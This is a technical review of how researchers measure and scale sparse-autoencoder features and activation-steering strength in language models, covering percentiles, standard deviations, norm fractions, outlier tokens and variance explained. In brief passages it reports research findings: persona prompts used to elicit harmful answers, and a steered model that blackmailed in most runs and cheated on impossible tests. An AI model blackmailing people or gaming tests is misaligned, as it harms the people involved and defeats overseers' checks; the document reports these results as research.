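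With that setting, the models gave nearly 60 percent fewer harmful responses to 1,100 prompts that used a persona to elicit them. Anthropic's summary of the work gives the reduction as roughly 50 percent. Lu and colleagues found no loss of performance on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the setting by its scores on these same tests, so the results are probably slightly inflated. The cap also had to act on several layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

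It is less clear whether they count percentiles from the top or the bottom. The default persona sits at one extreme of the axis, so its average projection should rank near the top of a dataset full of role-play, yet they place it at about the 25th percentile. An appendix also describes a cap at the 1st percentile as stricter than one at the 25th. Both details make sense if they count from the top. In that case, the 25th-percentile cap changes about three quarters of the calibration samples instead of one quarter, and anyone who counted from the bottom, as is usual, would get a much weaker intervention.

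The method suits this axis because every token has a projection on it, so quantiles over active tokens and over all tokens are the same. But for an SAE feature that fires on 0.1 percent of tokens, the 25th percentile over all tokens is zero, and a floor of zero does nothing. A floor at the 25th percentile of its active values would switch the feature on at the 99.9 percent of tokens where it is normally off. A ceiling at the 99th percentile of its active values would make more sense, since it would affect only the strongest 1 percent of the feature's activations.

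*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) uses the upper limit of the percentile scale as the cutoff for steering. The method scores how poorly a prompt's activation matches the examples behind the steering direction, then ranks that score among the scores of reference activations. Steering runs at full strength up to a chosen percentile, weakens linearly above it, and stops when the score exceeds every reference score. If the chosen percentile is the 90th, a prompt at the 95th gets half the strength. How far a prompt lies beyond the reference range doesn't matter, because the method applies no steering to any prompt there.

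A percentile still depends on the dataset it was computed from. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) compared Qwen3-32B's default state in 31 languages with the cap calibrated in English. Only the English default was above the cap, so in the other 30 languages the cap would alter the model's behaviour even when nothing had gone wrong.

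That count can make the shifts seem larger than they are, because the cap lies close to the English default and a small shift is enough to fall below it. The size of the shift is more informative. The default state was generally further below the cap in languages with less text on the web (rank correlation 0.83). Yoo and colleagues measured these positions but did not run the capped model in each language, so the cap's effect on its answers is unknown. They suggest calibrating the threshold separately for each language, which would keep the percentile the same but change the value of τ.

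### Standard deviations and firing rate

Unlike quantiles, units of standard deviation preserve the relative distances between activations and have no upper limit. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes a feature's arbitrary scale, as dividing by the maximum does. For sparse features, however, the result depends strongly on the firing rate.

Take a feature that is either 0 or 10. Its mean is 10p, and its standard deviation over all tokens is:

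10 × √(p(1 − p))

| Firing rate | Standard deviation | Ten deviations | Deviations needed to reach 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 | 30 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.32 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.01% | 0.10 | 1.0 | 100 |

Adding ten standard deviations therefore gives the feature about its natural strength at a firing rate of 1 percent, but only a tenth of it at 0.01 percent. The feature is equally strong whenever it fires, so only the firing rate causes this difference. The median firing rates of 0.24 and 1.10 percent from *Features that Make a Difference* would give standard deviations that differ by a factor of 2.1. The standard deviation also depends on the corpus. If a legal feature fires four times as often in contracts as in web text, its standard deviation is roughly twice as large in contracts.

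This dependence is reasonable when the aim is to measure a feature's overall importance, because a feature that fires more often contributes more to the reconstruction overall. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* defines importance as the average squared activation over all tokens, which for a rare feature is almost the square of this standard deviation. But in steering, the experimenter decides where the feature is on, so its natural frequency has no obvious bearing on how strong the steering should be.

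Computing the standard deviation over only the active tokens removes the effect of the firing rate, but the result measures how much a feature varies when it is on, which can be very different from how strong it is. The feature that is either 0 or 10 always has the same value when active, so its active deviation is zero and activations can't be divided by it. If its active values were spread evenly between 9.5 and 10.5, the deviation would be 0.29, and an ordinary activation of 10 would equal 35 deviations. For exponentially distributed activations, the average active value equals one deviation.

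The two versions are related. If μ and s are the mean and standard deviation over active tokens, the variance over all tokens is:

p s² + p(1 − p)μ²

Reporting p, μ and s separately lets readers calculate either standard deviation and see why two features differ. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data, uses similar parameters to generate its features. Each feature fires with its own probability, at a strength drawn from a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. Negative values are set to zero.

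### Steering by standard deviations

The standard deviation of a projection doesn't depend on a firing rate, because a projection has a value on every token. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used this unit to make LLaMA-7B answer questions more truthfully. They steered the outputs of 48 selected attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. For each head, they found a direction θ associated with true answers, measured the standard deviation σ of the head's activations along it, and added ασθ. They settled on α = 15, which is far outside the natural range, since a value 15 standard deviations from the mean would essentially never occur in a normal distribution.

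The same number of standard deviations had different effects along different directions. Li and colleagues tuned α separately for several kinds of direction and settled on 20 for two of them. Steering by 20 standard deviations along the difference between the means for true and false answers raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 30.5 to 42.3 percent. Steering by the same amount along random directions raised it only to 31.2 percent and barely changed the model's predictions on ordinary text.

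Guo and colleagues applied the same idea to SAE features, in addition to using the multiples of the maximum described earlier. They projected the residual stream onto a feature's decoder vector and steered by 0.25, 2, 5 and 10 standard deviations of that projection. Other features with overlapping decoder vectors also contribute to the projection, so it can vary even where the feature itself is zero.

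Their standard deviations are also small, because they calculated them within groups of prompts that shared a task, an answer and a length, which excludes most of the variation in ordinary text. A push of a quarter of a standard deviation typically changed the probability of the answer by less than 0.1 percent. At 10 standard deviations, the effect still usually had the predicted direction, and their linear predictions failed less widely than at five times the maximum. Ten standard deviations was therefore probably a smaller push than five times the maximum for many features.

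CORAL, by Miao and colleagues, scales SAE steering by the standard deviation of each coordinate of the model's activations, rather than of each feature. It adds up the decoder vectors of selected features, weighted by each feature's current activation and estimated usefulness, and multiplies each coordinate of the sum by that coordinate's standard deviation. This converts the sum from the scale of the SAE's standardised inputs back to the model's scale. A feature that is inactive on a token adds nothing there.

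The steering did not improve accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which fell by 0.12 percentage points with 128 features. CORAL's large improvements come from a separate method that adjusts the answer probabilities directly, so they are not evidence for the unit.

Miao and colleagues also compare their method with *Inference-Time Intervention*, but the formula they give for it adds α times a direction of length 1 and leaves out σ. If σ is 0.2, an α of 15 adds a vector of length 3 in the original method and length 15 in their formula.

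## Fractions of the residual-stream norm

Maximum multiples, quantiles and standard deviations compare an activation with other values of the same feature or direction, and ignore the rest of the model's state. A norm fraction compares it with that state. It divides the length of a contribution, or of a steering push, by the length (the norm) of the residual-stream vector x. For a raw activation aᵢ in the model's original scale, the norm fraction is:

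aᵢ‖dᵢ‖ / ‖x‖

When steering by addition, |α| replaces aᵢ. A contribution of 30 in a vector of length 60 has a norm fraction of 0.5. Like contribution size, the fraction does not depend on the SAE's arbitrary scales. It can exceed 1, so the unit also covers very large steering additions.

Converting a multiple of a feature's maximum activation to a norm fraction requires the length of the feature's largest contribution to the residual stream. If the residual stream has length 100, steering at 5 times the maximum gives a norm fraction of 0.4 for a feature whose largest contribution has length 8, and 0.1 for one whose largest contribution has length 2.

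### One length per layer or one per token

Researchers use two versions of the unit. Let x be a token's residual-stream vector at the steered layer, r the norm fraction, and d̂ the decoder vector scaled to length 1. The first version uses the average length N of the layer's residual-stream vectors over some dataset, so steering changes x to x + rNd̂. The second uses the length of each token's own vector, so steering changes x to x + r‖x‖d̂.

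With the layer average, the push has the same length on every token. With per-token lengths, the push has the same size relative to every token. For r = 0.5, an average length of 100 and a push at right angles to the state, the two versions turn the state by these angles:

| Token's length | Push (layer average) | Turn | Push (per token) | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 45° | 25 | 27° |
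| 100 | 50 | 27° | 50 | 27° |
| 150 | 50 | 18° | 75 | 27° |

The layer average depends on the text used to measure it, whereas the per-token version needs no reference dataset.

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) scales its steering strengths by the layer's norm because norms grow with model size. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) measures the layer's typical norm on unsteered text and reports each strength as both a fraction of that norm and a raw coefficient. Reporting both is good practice because others need the coefficient to repeat the experiment and the fraction to compare it with their own.

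*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) rejects this unit. It steers a vision-language model along the difference between its mean state on frightening scenes and its mean state on neutral ones. In the three layers it considers, that difference has a length of 33 to 59, while the residual stream has a mean length of about 244 to 391. A push equal to the whole norm would therefore be about seven times the difference, and the paper predicts that it would produce broken text. This argues only against a fraction of 1, since a fraction of about 0.14 would match the difference. By the same ratio, a fraction of 0.5 in this model would be three or four times the difference.

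### How a push changes length and direction

The effect of a push on the state depends on the norm fraction r and on the cosine k between the state and the push. Dividing everything by ‖x‖ turns the state into a vector of length 1 and the push into a vector of length r. The squared length of their sum is 1 + 2rk + r², so:

new length / old length = √(1 + 2rk + r²)

The sum's dot product with the original unit vector is 1 + rk. Dividing by the new length gives the cosine between the old and new states:

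cosine = (1 + rk) / √(1 + 2rk + r²)

If the push is at right angles to the state, k is 0 and the cosine is 1 divided by the length ratio.

| Norm fraction r | Length ratio | Cosine | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.995 | 6° |
| 0.3 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 17° |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 27° |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 2 | 2.24 | 0.45 | 63° |
| 10 | 10.05 | 0.10 | 84° |

A small steering vector mostly rotates the residual-stream state and barely lengthens it. As the vector grows, the state comes to point nearly along it, so further increases mostly add length. Raising the steering strength from 2 to 10 times the state's original norm rotates the state by only 21° more.

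The effect of a push also depends on the starting cosine, k. At r = 0.6, a push with k = 0.3 makes the state 31 percent longer and turns it by 26°. With k = −0.3, a push of the same size leaves the length unchanged and turns the state by 35°. Amplifying an active feature usually resembles the first case and suppressing it the second, so coefficients of α and −α can change the state by different amounts.

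*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proves that the updates from later layers stay below a fixed bound however large the steering vector is, because each layer normalises its input. A large enough steering vector therefore outweighs everything those layers add, and the final state points almost entirely along the steering direction. This helps explain why very strong steering makes a model repeat the same few tokens.

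### Measured norms in three models

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) chose their coefficients to suit the norms of three models. They added unit decoder vectors at every token and measured the average norm over the prompt tokens of six prompts. The last column compares the variety of words in steered and unsteered text, using the main feature in each model's experiments at the largest positive coefficient.

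| Model | Mean norm | Largest coefficient | Fraction of mean | Word variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1577 | 1000 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 772 | 400 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 10 | 0.29 | 1.09 |

The raw coefficients differ by a factor of 100, but the fractions differ by a factor of only about two, so using fractions removes most of the difference in scale between models. The fractions also match the order of the models' text deterioration, which is worst at the largest fraction and absent at the smallest.

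However, these averages don't match the measured geometry. A push of 1000 on Qwen is 0.63 of the average norm of 1577, which should make the state about 1.18 times as long. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured a length ratio of 1.57 and a cosine of 0.64. The formula gives those values if the push is at right angles to a state about 830 long, a norm fraction of 1.2.

They attribute the gap to the tokens in the model's answers, which have a mean norm of only about 840. But they also state that they averaged the ratio of 1.57 over prompt tokens, so the norm of answer tokens can't explain the gap. That ratio implies that the typical prompt token also had a norm of about 830. The ratios at coefficients of −500 and −1500 (1.17 and 2.07) both imply a norm between 820 and 830.

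A few prompt tokens with extremely long residual-stream vectors would explain both numbers. If 19 of a prompt's 20 tokens have vectors of length 830, one vector of length 15,770 raises the mean to 1577. That vector would hardly affect the average length ratio, because a push of 1000 changes its length by only 0.2 percent.

The mismatch is larger on Llama. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added vectors of norm 17.9 to the state in random directions, which should be nearly at right angles to it. If the state had the mean norm of 35, this should make it 1.12 times as long, but they measured 1.74. That implies a typical norm of about 13, little more than a third of the mean. The largest Llama coefficient in the table would then be about 0.8 of a typical token's norm instead of 0.29.

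### Long outlier tokens and the mean

Tokens with norms this large are common in language models. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* describes outliers in Llama and Qwen models that often exceed typical values by several orders of magnitude and appear only in intermediate layers, where most steering experiments take place. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), the largest entry in a baseline model's residual stream was 17,536, on the first token at layer 8. A vector's norm is at least as large as its largest entry, so that token's norm was at least 17,536. In a version of the model with a different attention design, no entry exceeded 378.

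How much one such token raises the mean depends on the length of the prompt. Suppose the first token has a norm of 10,000, every other token has a norm of 100, and an experimenter steers at 0.2 of the mean:

| Tokens in prompt | Mean norm | Median norm | Push | Fraction of an ordinary token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 595 | 100 | 119 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 199 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 120 | 100 | 24 | 0.24 |
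| 2,000 | 105 | 100 | 21 | 0.21 |

A steering strength of 0.2 times the mean norm is mild if the researcher calibrated on long documents but destructive if they calibrated on short questions. The median norm is the same in every row.

The size of the problem also varies between models. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that in Gemma 7B all tokens start with very high norms. The model then reduces the norms of the other tokens rather than increasing the first token's, and raises them again in its late layers, so the ratio of mean to median would be largest in the middle layers. In an 18-layer robot-control model, *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) found an entry on the first token that was 1,049 to 3,784 times the median entry. That entry met the usual definition of an outlier in every layer except the first.

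Leaving out the first token helps, but it doesn't always remove every outlier. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) tested prompts preceded by a beginning-of-text marker. In Mixtral-8x7B, only some of the outliers moved to the marker, so a mean that excludes just the marker would still include the rest. A median over all tokens avoids the need to find the outliers. Outlier tokens also distort total variance, another common divisor.

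Per-token fractions don't require an average, but they turn outlier tokens as far as any others. At r = 0.5, a token of length 10,000 receives a push of 5,000 and turns by 27°. A push set from the median would turn it by less than a third of a degree. Models use these outliers as attention sinks, where attention heads can put attention they have no other use for, so turning one could disturb every later token that attends to it. A researcher who wants per-token fractions can avoid this risk by steering only the tokens the model generates.

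### The same fraction in different models

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) use per-token fractions and write that a given fraction has the same meaning at every layer and in every model. They steered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B at one layer each, tried fractions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and kept the best-scoring one.

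The claim is nearly right geometrically. A fraction of 0.6 always adds a vector 0.6 times as long as the state, and the angle the state turns through then depends only on the initial cosine between the state and the steering direction. But the best fraction for steering towards truthful answers along a difference of means varied by model. It was 0.7 on Llama, 0.6 on Qwen and 0.4 on Gemma, and each model's best fraction was the same on both halves of the data.

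The best fraction varied even more between concepts. With the same kind of direction on Llama, it ranged from 0.1 to 1 across 50 concepts. For sixteen of them it was 0.1, the lowest nonzero setting, which may only mean that steering towards those concepts never worked well.

The evidence for this unit is stronger with directions from Xenos and colleagues' own method, which removes variation shared with other concepts. The median best fraction over the 50 concepts was 0.6 on Llama, 0.6 on Qwen and 0.7 on Gemma, and on each model 35 to 41 of the 50 fell between 0.5 and 0.8. A researcher starting with a new concept on a new model could sensibly try 0.6 first. Removing the shared variation may make the scale more uniform because less of the steering goes into unrelated changes. The best fractions are noisy, though, because Xenos and colleagues chose each one by its score on only ten instructions.

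Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) shows how much the useful range can vary within one model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues computed directions for emotions such as desperation and calm in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they state every strength relative to the layer's average residual-stream norm over a large dataset. Their definition doesn't specify whether the average includes outlier tokens, but a large dataset probably contains long documents, in which outliers matter less.

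In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities, with steering at 0.5 applied to the words describing some of them. Steering with "blissful" raised those activities' Elo scores by 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Other experiments used lower strengths. In a scenario that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, it blackmailed in 72 percent of runs when steered at 0.05 towards "desperate" and in none when steered at 0.05 towards "calm". On programming tasks with impossible tests, increasing the "desperate" steering strength from −0.1 to 0.1 raised the rate of cheating from about 5 percent to about 70 percent.

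A strength of 0.5 was reasonable in the preference experiment, while 0.05 had dramatic effects in the blackmail experiment. The preference experiment steered only the words for some activities and measured a single choice, whereas a blackmail attempt, like a refusal, takes many tokens. The preference experiment also steered several layers at once. Adding 0.5 of the norm in the same direction at five layers would total 2.5 norms if the norm stayed the same and later layers did not undo the additions. A norm fraction is hard to interpret unless the report also states which tokens and how many layers were steered.

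A later experiment repeated part of this work on two open models, Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B, to find out which emotions make models agree with users' false claims. It set steering strength as a fraction of the residual-stream norm and steered both models at layer 40, just under two thirds of the way through. The main tests ran from −0.5 to 0.5 on Qwen but only from −0.2 to 0.2 on Gemma, because Gemma became unstable at larger fractions that were still usable on Qwen.

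This is evidence against using one range for all models, but it doesn't directly contradict Xenos and colleagues, who scaled by each token's own norm. If outliers had made Gemma's measured norm three times that of a typical token, a setting of 0.2 would be 0.6 of a typical token's norm, which is within the range they found to work on a smaller Gemma. Publishing the median alongside the mean would show how much of the difference comes from measurement and how much from the model.

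Correcting for outliers doesn't remove the difference between the models in Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's study either. Steering Llama by about 0.8 of a typical token's norm left the variety of words intact, while steering Qwen by about 0.6 along a feature for AI disclaimers cut it to 0.46 of normal. The features and SAEs also differ, so the gap may not come from the models alone.

Layers of a single model can also respond differently to the same norm fraction. *Look Before You Steer* multiplies the steering coefficient by the layer's norm, so equal coefficients are equal norm fractions. In the smaller of its two models, the norm was about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24, where the text became incoherent. The paper attributes this to the added vector being 2.5 times as long at layer 24, but the residual-stream norm was also 2.5 times as large, so the vector's relative size was the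 same. Either something else made the later layer more fragile, or a few outliers raised its norm. In the larger model, the late layer was harder to steer, and most features needed coefficients above the range tested.

### Equal pushes in different directions

Even within one layer, the damage from a push of a given length depends on its direction. Adding three unit decoder vectors at right angles, each with coefficient c, produces a push about 1.73c long. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified three features in Gemma at a coefficient of 200, for a total length of 345, and compared this with pushes of the same length in random directions. On unrelated tasks such as writing a recipe, 58.3 percent of answers broke down with the three features, compared with 1.7 percent with random directions.

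The result on Qwen was less one-sided. Suppressing three features and pushing in random directions both lengthened the state by 50 to 58 percent and left it with a cosine of 0.64 to the original. A simple test for repetition and very short text flagged 8.5 percent of answers as broken with random directions and 4.2 percent with the features suppressed. But in 7 of 72 answers, suppressing the features caused a different failure, in which the model kept the form of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes. Random directions caused this failure in 6 of 2,400 answers.

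Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, offer a measure that takes direction into account. They define the side effects of moving the state from x to x′ as:

(x′ − x)ᵀ Σ (x′ − x)

The matrix Σ is the average of xxᵀ over reference text, so for a push δ of a given length, δᵀΣδ is larger along directions where the mean squared activation is larger. If the mean squared activation is 9 along one direction and 1 along another, with no correlation between them, a push of length 2 gives δᵀΣδ = 36 along the first and 4 along the second, even though both pushes are the same fraction of the residual-stream norm.

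On Qwen 2.5 14B, this measure had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks as steering changed. It is less convenient as a unit because it requires a D × D matrix for every layer. Nguyen and colleagues use it to choose the least harmful way to reach a given cosine with the steering direction, and they specify steering strength by that cosine.

### Angle and length as two numbers

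Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, argue that steering needs two numbers, because adding a vector changes both the state's direction and its length. They write the steered state as:

x′ = β‖x‖ (γd̂ + √(1 − γ²) v)

Here v is the unit vector along the component of x perpendicular to d̂. The number γ is the cosine of the angle between the steered state and the steering direction, and β is the factor by which the state's length changes. Setting γ = 0.5 and β = 1 rotates the state to 60° from the steering direction without changing its length.

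Ordinary adding ties the two numbers together. If the state starts at right angles to the steering direction, reaching a given γ requires a norm fraction of γ/√(1 − γ²), and the state becomes 1/√(1 − γ²) times as long:

| Target cosine γ | Norm fraction to add | Length ratio β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 1.40 |

Aparin and Gaintseva tested the decomposition on seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the residual stream. Classifiers given only the vector's direction did about as well as those given the whole vector, while those given only its length did little better than chance.

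They then compared six ways of steering, all applied three quarters of the way through the model. Some kept the length fixed, others let it grow, and some set γ separately for each token. With γ fixed, changing β had little effect on how well steering achieved its aim but strongly affected text quality. At γ = 0.7, a β of 1.2 gave the best predictions of ordinary text in every test. Small increases in length reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of up to 1.8. The best β may be higher than 1.2, since that was the largest value they tried.

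They suggest that a longer state leaves more room for information unrelated to the steered concept. By the formula, at γ = 0.7, the part of the state at right angles to the steering direction shrinks to 0.71 of its original size when β = 1 and to 0.86 when β = 1.2. It doesn't shrink at all when β = 1.4, the length that plain adding produces. The next layer normalises its input, so β doesn't affect the vector it receives. But the layer adds its update to the unnormalised state, and if the original information there has shrunk, later updates could outweigh it.

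Aparin and Gaintseva found that token norms vary far more in Gemma than in most Llama and Qwen models. A steering strength set from the layer's average norm therefore produces a wider range of angles in Gemma, and even a moderate average strength may rotate the tokens with the smallest norms too far. Reporting the median and spread of γ and β over the steered tokens would show this, and calculating γ and β requires only the state before and after steering.

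## Variance explained

Variance explained is similar to a norm fraction, but it compares a contribution with the model's state over a whole dataset instead of at one token, and it uses squared lengths. Researchers use the term both for how well an entire SAE reconstructs a model's activations and for how much a single feature accounts for. The score for an entire SAE has a standard formula with some variants, while the single-feature share has at least three reasonable definitions that can give very different values.

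### The figure for a whole SAE

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance of the activations:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here E is an average over tokens and x̄ is the mean state. Explained variance is 1 − FVU, which *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) equates with the R² of ordinary regression. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than predicting the mean state. FVU can also exceed 1, as *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2025) points out.

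Templeton and colleagues report that their SAEs explained at least 65 percent of the variance, an FVU of at most 0.35. This figure describes all of an SAE's features together and doesn't measure any single feature. A low FVU also doesn't guarantee useful features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* notes that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token could reconstruct activations perfectly and still have no interesting structure.

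Several papers use the same name for a different calculation:

- **No centring.** Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, divide by the mean squared length of the states without subtracting their mean. If the mean state has a squared length of 75, the variance is 25 and the error is 5, the unexplained fraction is 0.05 by their formula and 0.20 by the standard one.
- **Variance of the error.** *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability and Accuracy* (2025) puts the variance of the error in the numerator. A reconstruction that is off by the same vector on every token then counts as perfect.
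- **Correlation.** *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) adds up squared correlations between each coordinate and its reconstruction. A reconstruction that halves every deviation from the mean gets full marks, although its FVU is 0.25.
- **Averaging per token.** Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, train on each token's error divided by that token's squared length, but evaluate with the standard formula. Suppose one token has a squared length of 100 and an error of 30, and another has 10,000 and 100. The average of the two ratios is 0.155, while the total error over the total squared length is 0.013.

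### Three shares for one feature

Let s be a feature's contribution size on a token, u its decoder vector scaled to length 1, and r the error x − x̂. Let V be the mean squared distance of the states from a fixed baseline, for now the SAE's constant vector b₀. Three ways to give the feature a share of V are:

- **Contribution share:** the mean squared contribution size, E[s²], divided by V.
- **Removal share:** the rise in mean squared error when the feature is set to zero, divided by V.
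- **Solo share:** the fall in mean squared error when the feature is added to b₀ with no other features, divided by V.

Setting the feature to zero changes the error from r to r + su, and the squared length of the new error is ‖r‖² + 2s(r · u) + s². Subtracting ‖r‖² and averaging gives:

removal share = contribution share + 2E[s(r · u)] / V

The extra term is twice the mean product of the contribution's size and the error's component along the feature's direction, u. It is zero if each activation minimizes the error given the other features, because no error then remains along u.

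An L1 penalty prevents this by pushing activations below their best values, an effect that *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) calls shrinkage. If the best contribution size is 10 and the SAE gives 8, an error of 2 remains along the feature. The mean squared contribution is 64, but removing the feature raises the squared error by 96, from 4 to 100. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found shrinkage of about this size in an L1 SAE. It kept the same features active on each input and refitted only their activations. The activations rose by nearly a quarter on average, and the refit closed 91 percent of the reconstruction gap. In a TopK SAE, the average size of the activations did not change.

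The solo share also depends on overlap between features. If kᵢⱼ is the cosine between the decoder vectors of features i and j, expanding the squares gives:

solo share = removal share + (2/V) × Σ kᵢⱼ E[sᵢsⱼ], summed over all other features j

Take two features that are always active with a contribution size of 1, have a cosine of 0.5 and reconstruct the state perfectly. The total squared length is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3. Removing either feature leaves an error of length 1, and so does using either alone:

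| Measure | Calculation | Each feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution share | 1 / 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Removal share | (1 − 0) / 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Solo share | (3 − 1) / 3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

None of the columns of shares adds up to 1, even though the SAE explains all of the variance, because part of the squared length comes from the overlap between the two features. The removal share counts this part for neither feature, and the solo share counts it for both.

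The same problem arises in regression, where most common measures of a variable's importance add up to R² only when the variables are uncorrelated (Groemping 2015). One of the two measures Groemping recommends in *Relative Importance for Linear Regression in R* averages a variable's contribution to R² over every order in which the variables could enter the model. For SAE features with fixed activations, this average is easy to compute. Squared error contains only terms for single features and pairs of features, so the average is exactly halfway between the removal share and the solo share. In the example, this average is 1/2 for each feature. With b₀ as the baseline, the averages always add up to the share that the whole SAE explains.

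The share of variance explained can also be negative, which means the reconstruction is further from the true states than the mean state is. Ognev and colleagues trained one set of features for four small language models, then tested reconstructions that kept only some of the 128 features active on each token. In Gemma 3, the share was about 0.82 with all 128 features, −0.21 with only the features that all four models had selected, and −1.87 with only the remaining features. The negative shares may be partly due to b₀, which need not equal the mean.

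If the baseline is the mean state, V is zero in the two-feature example, because both features are constant and the state never varies. To be consistent, each contribution should also be measured from its own mean, which replaces E[s²] with the variance of s. For a feature that is either off or at one fixed strength, this multiplies the contribution share by 1 − p, where p is the firing rate. The share halves for a feature active on half of all tokens but barely changes for a rare one.

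### Rare features and steering

The contribution share averages over all tokens, including those where the feature is zero. It therefore equals the firing rate times the mean squared contribution on active tokens, divided by V. With V = 10,000:

| Firing rate | Contribution size when active | Contribution share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.125% |
| 1% | 20 | 0.04% |
| 0.001% | 60 | 0.00036% |

When active, the rarest feature moves the reconstruction twelve times as far as the most common one, but its share is about 350 times smaller. Like the standard deviation over all tokens, the share is suited to summarizing a dataset. Training weights features similarly. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models an SAE's expected loss as the sum of each feature's loss weighted by how often the feature occurs.

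Averaging only over tokens where a feature is active avoids the dependence on firing rate. Cagnetta and Acevedo measured the share of a token's squared length that lies along a feature's decoder vector, after subtracting the layer's mean state. In layer 41 of Gemma 2 9B, the median was 1.2 percent for features that stay active over many tokens in a row and 0.29 percent for less persistent ones. Taking square roots gives norm fractions of about 0.11 and 0.05.

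Variance shares make poor steering units. Adding the same vector to every token moves the mean state but doesn't change any token's distance from it, so a steering push of any length has zero variance. Measuring from a fixed baseline instead gives the push a nonzero share, but squaring removes its sign, so amplifying and suppressing a feature look the same. This share is also the same for a contribution of 5 on every token and one of 50 on 1 percent of tokens.

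### Massive activations in the denominator

Outlier tokens distort total variance even more than they distort the mean norm, because variance squares each token's distance from the mean. If 1 percent of tokens lie 1,000 from the mean and the rest lie 50 from it, the outliers account for 80 percent of the variance.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how this affects FVU. Outliers tend to lie along one direction, which becomes the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the states vary most. Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 content variance. They define content FVU as the usual ratio after removing the PC1 component from both the error and the states. If w is PC1's share of the variance, then:

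total FVU = w × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w) × (content FVU)

The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so the term for PC1 is nearly zero and content FVU is about 1/(1 − w) times total FVU. This approximation held to within 0.2 percent in the nine language models checked, six of which are shown below. The SAEs use TopK with 64 active features and were trained on a middle layer and tested on Wikipedia text.

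| Model | Variance along PC1 | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 31 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 892 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

The Qwen SAE's total FVU is 1/180 of the Gemma 2 9B SAE's, but its content FVU is the highest, and therefore the worst, of the six SAEs.

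A single feature's share of variance has the same problem, because it is also divided by total variance. A feature whose mean squared contribution is 1 percent of the content variance has a 0.31 percent share of total variance in Gemma 2 9B, 0.03 percent in GPT-2 and 0.001 percent in Qwen. Differences in these shares between models would mostly reflect the models' outliers.

A vision model gives a more direct test, because researchers can remove its outliers. DINOv2 divides an image into patches and has a vector for each. It reuses some background patches to store intermediate results, and their vectors become very long. Register tokens are extra tokens that give the model somewhere else to store these results. Delisle and Tan compared the standard model, a version trained with registers, and the standard model with a register added afterwards, to which they redirected the output of 50 neurons:

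| Version of DINOv2 | Variance along PC1 | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 0.013 | 0.34 |
| Trained with registers | 4.0% | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Register added afterwards | 4.0% | 0.41 | 0.43 |

Registers raise the SAE's total FVU more than 30-fold but its content FVU by less than a third, so most of the apparent deterioration comes from a smaller denominator. The version with an added register is the better comparison because it keeps the standard model's trained weights, and its result is nearly the same.

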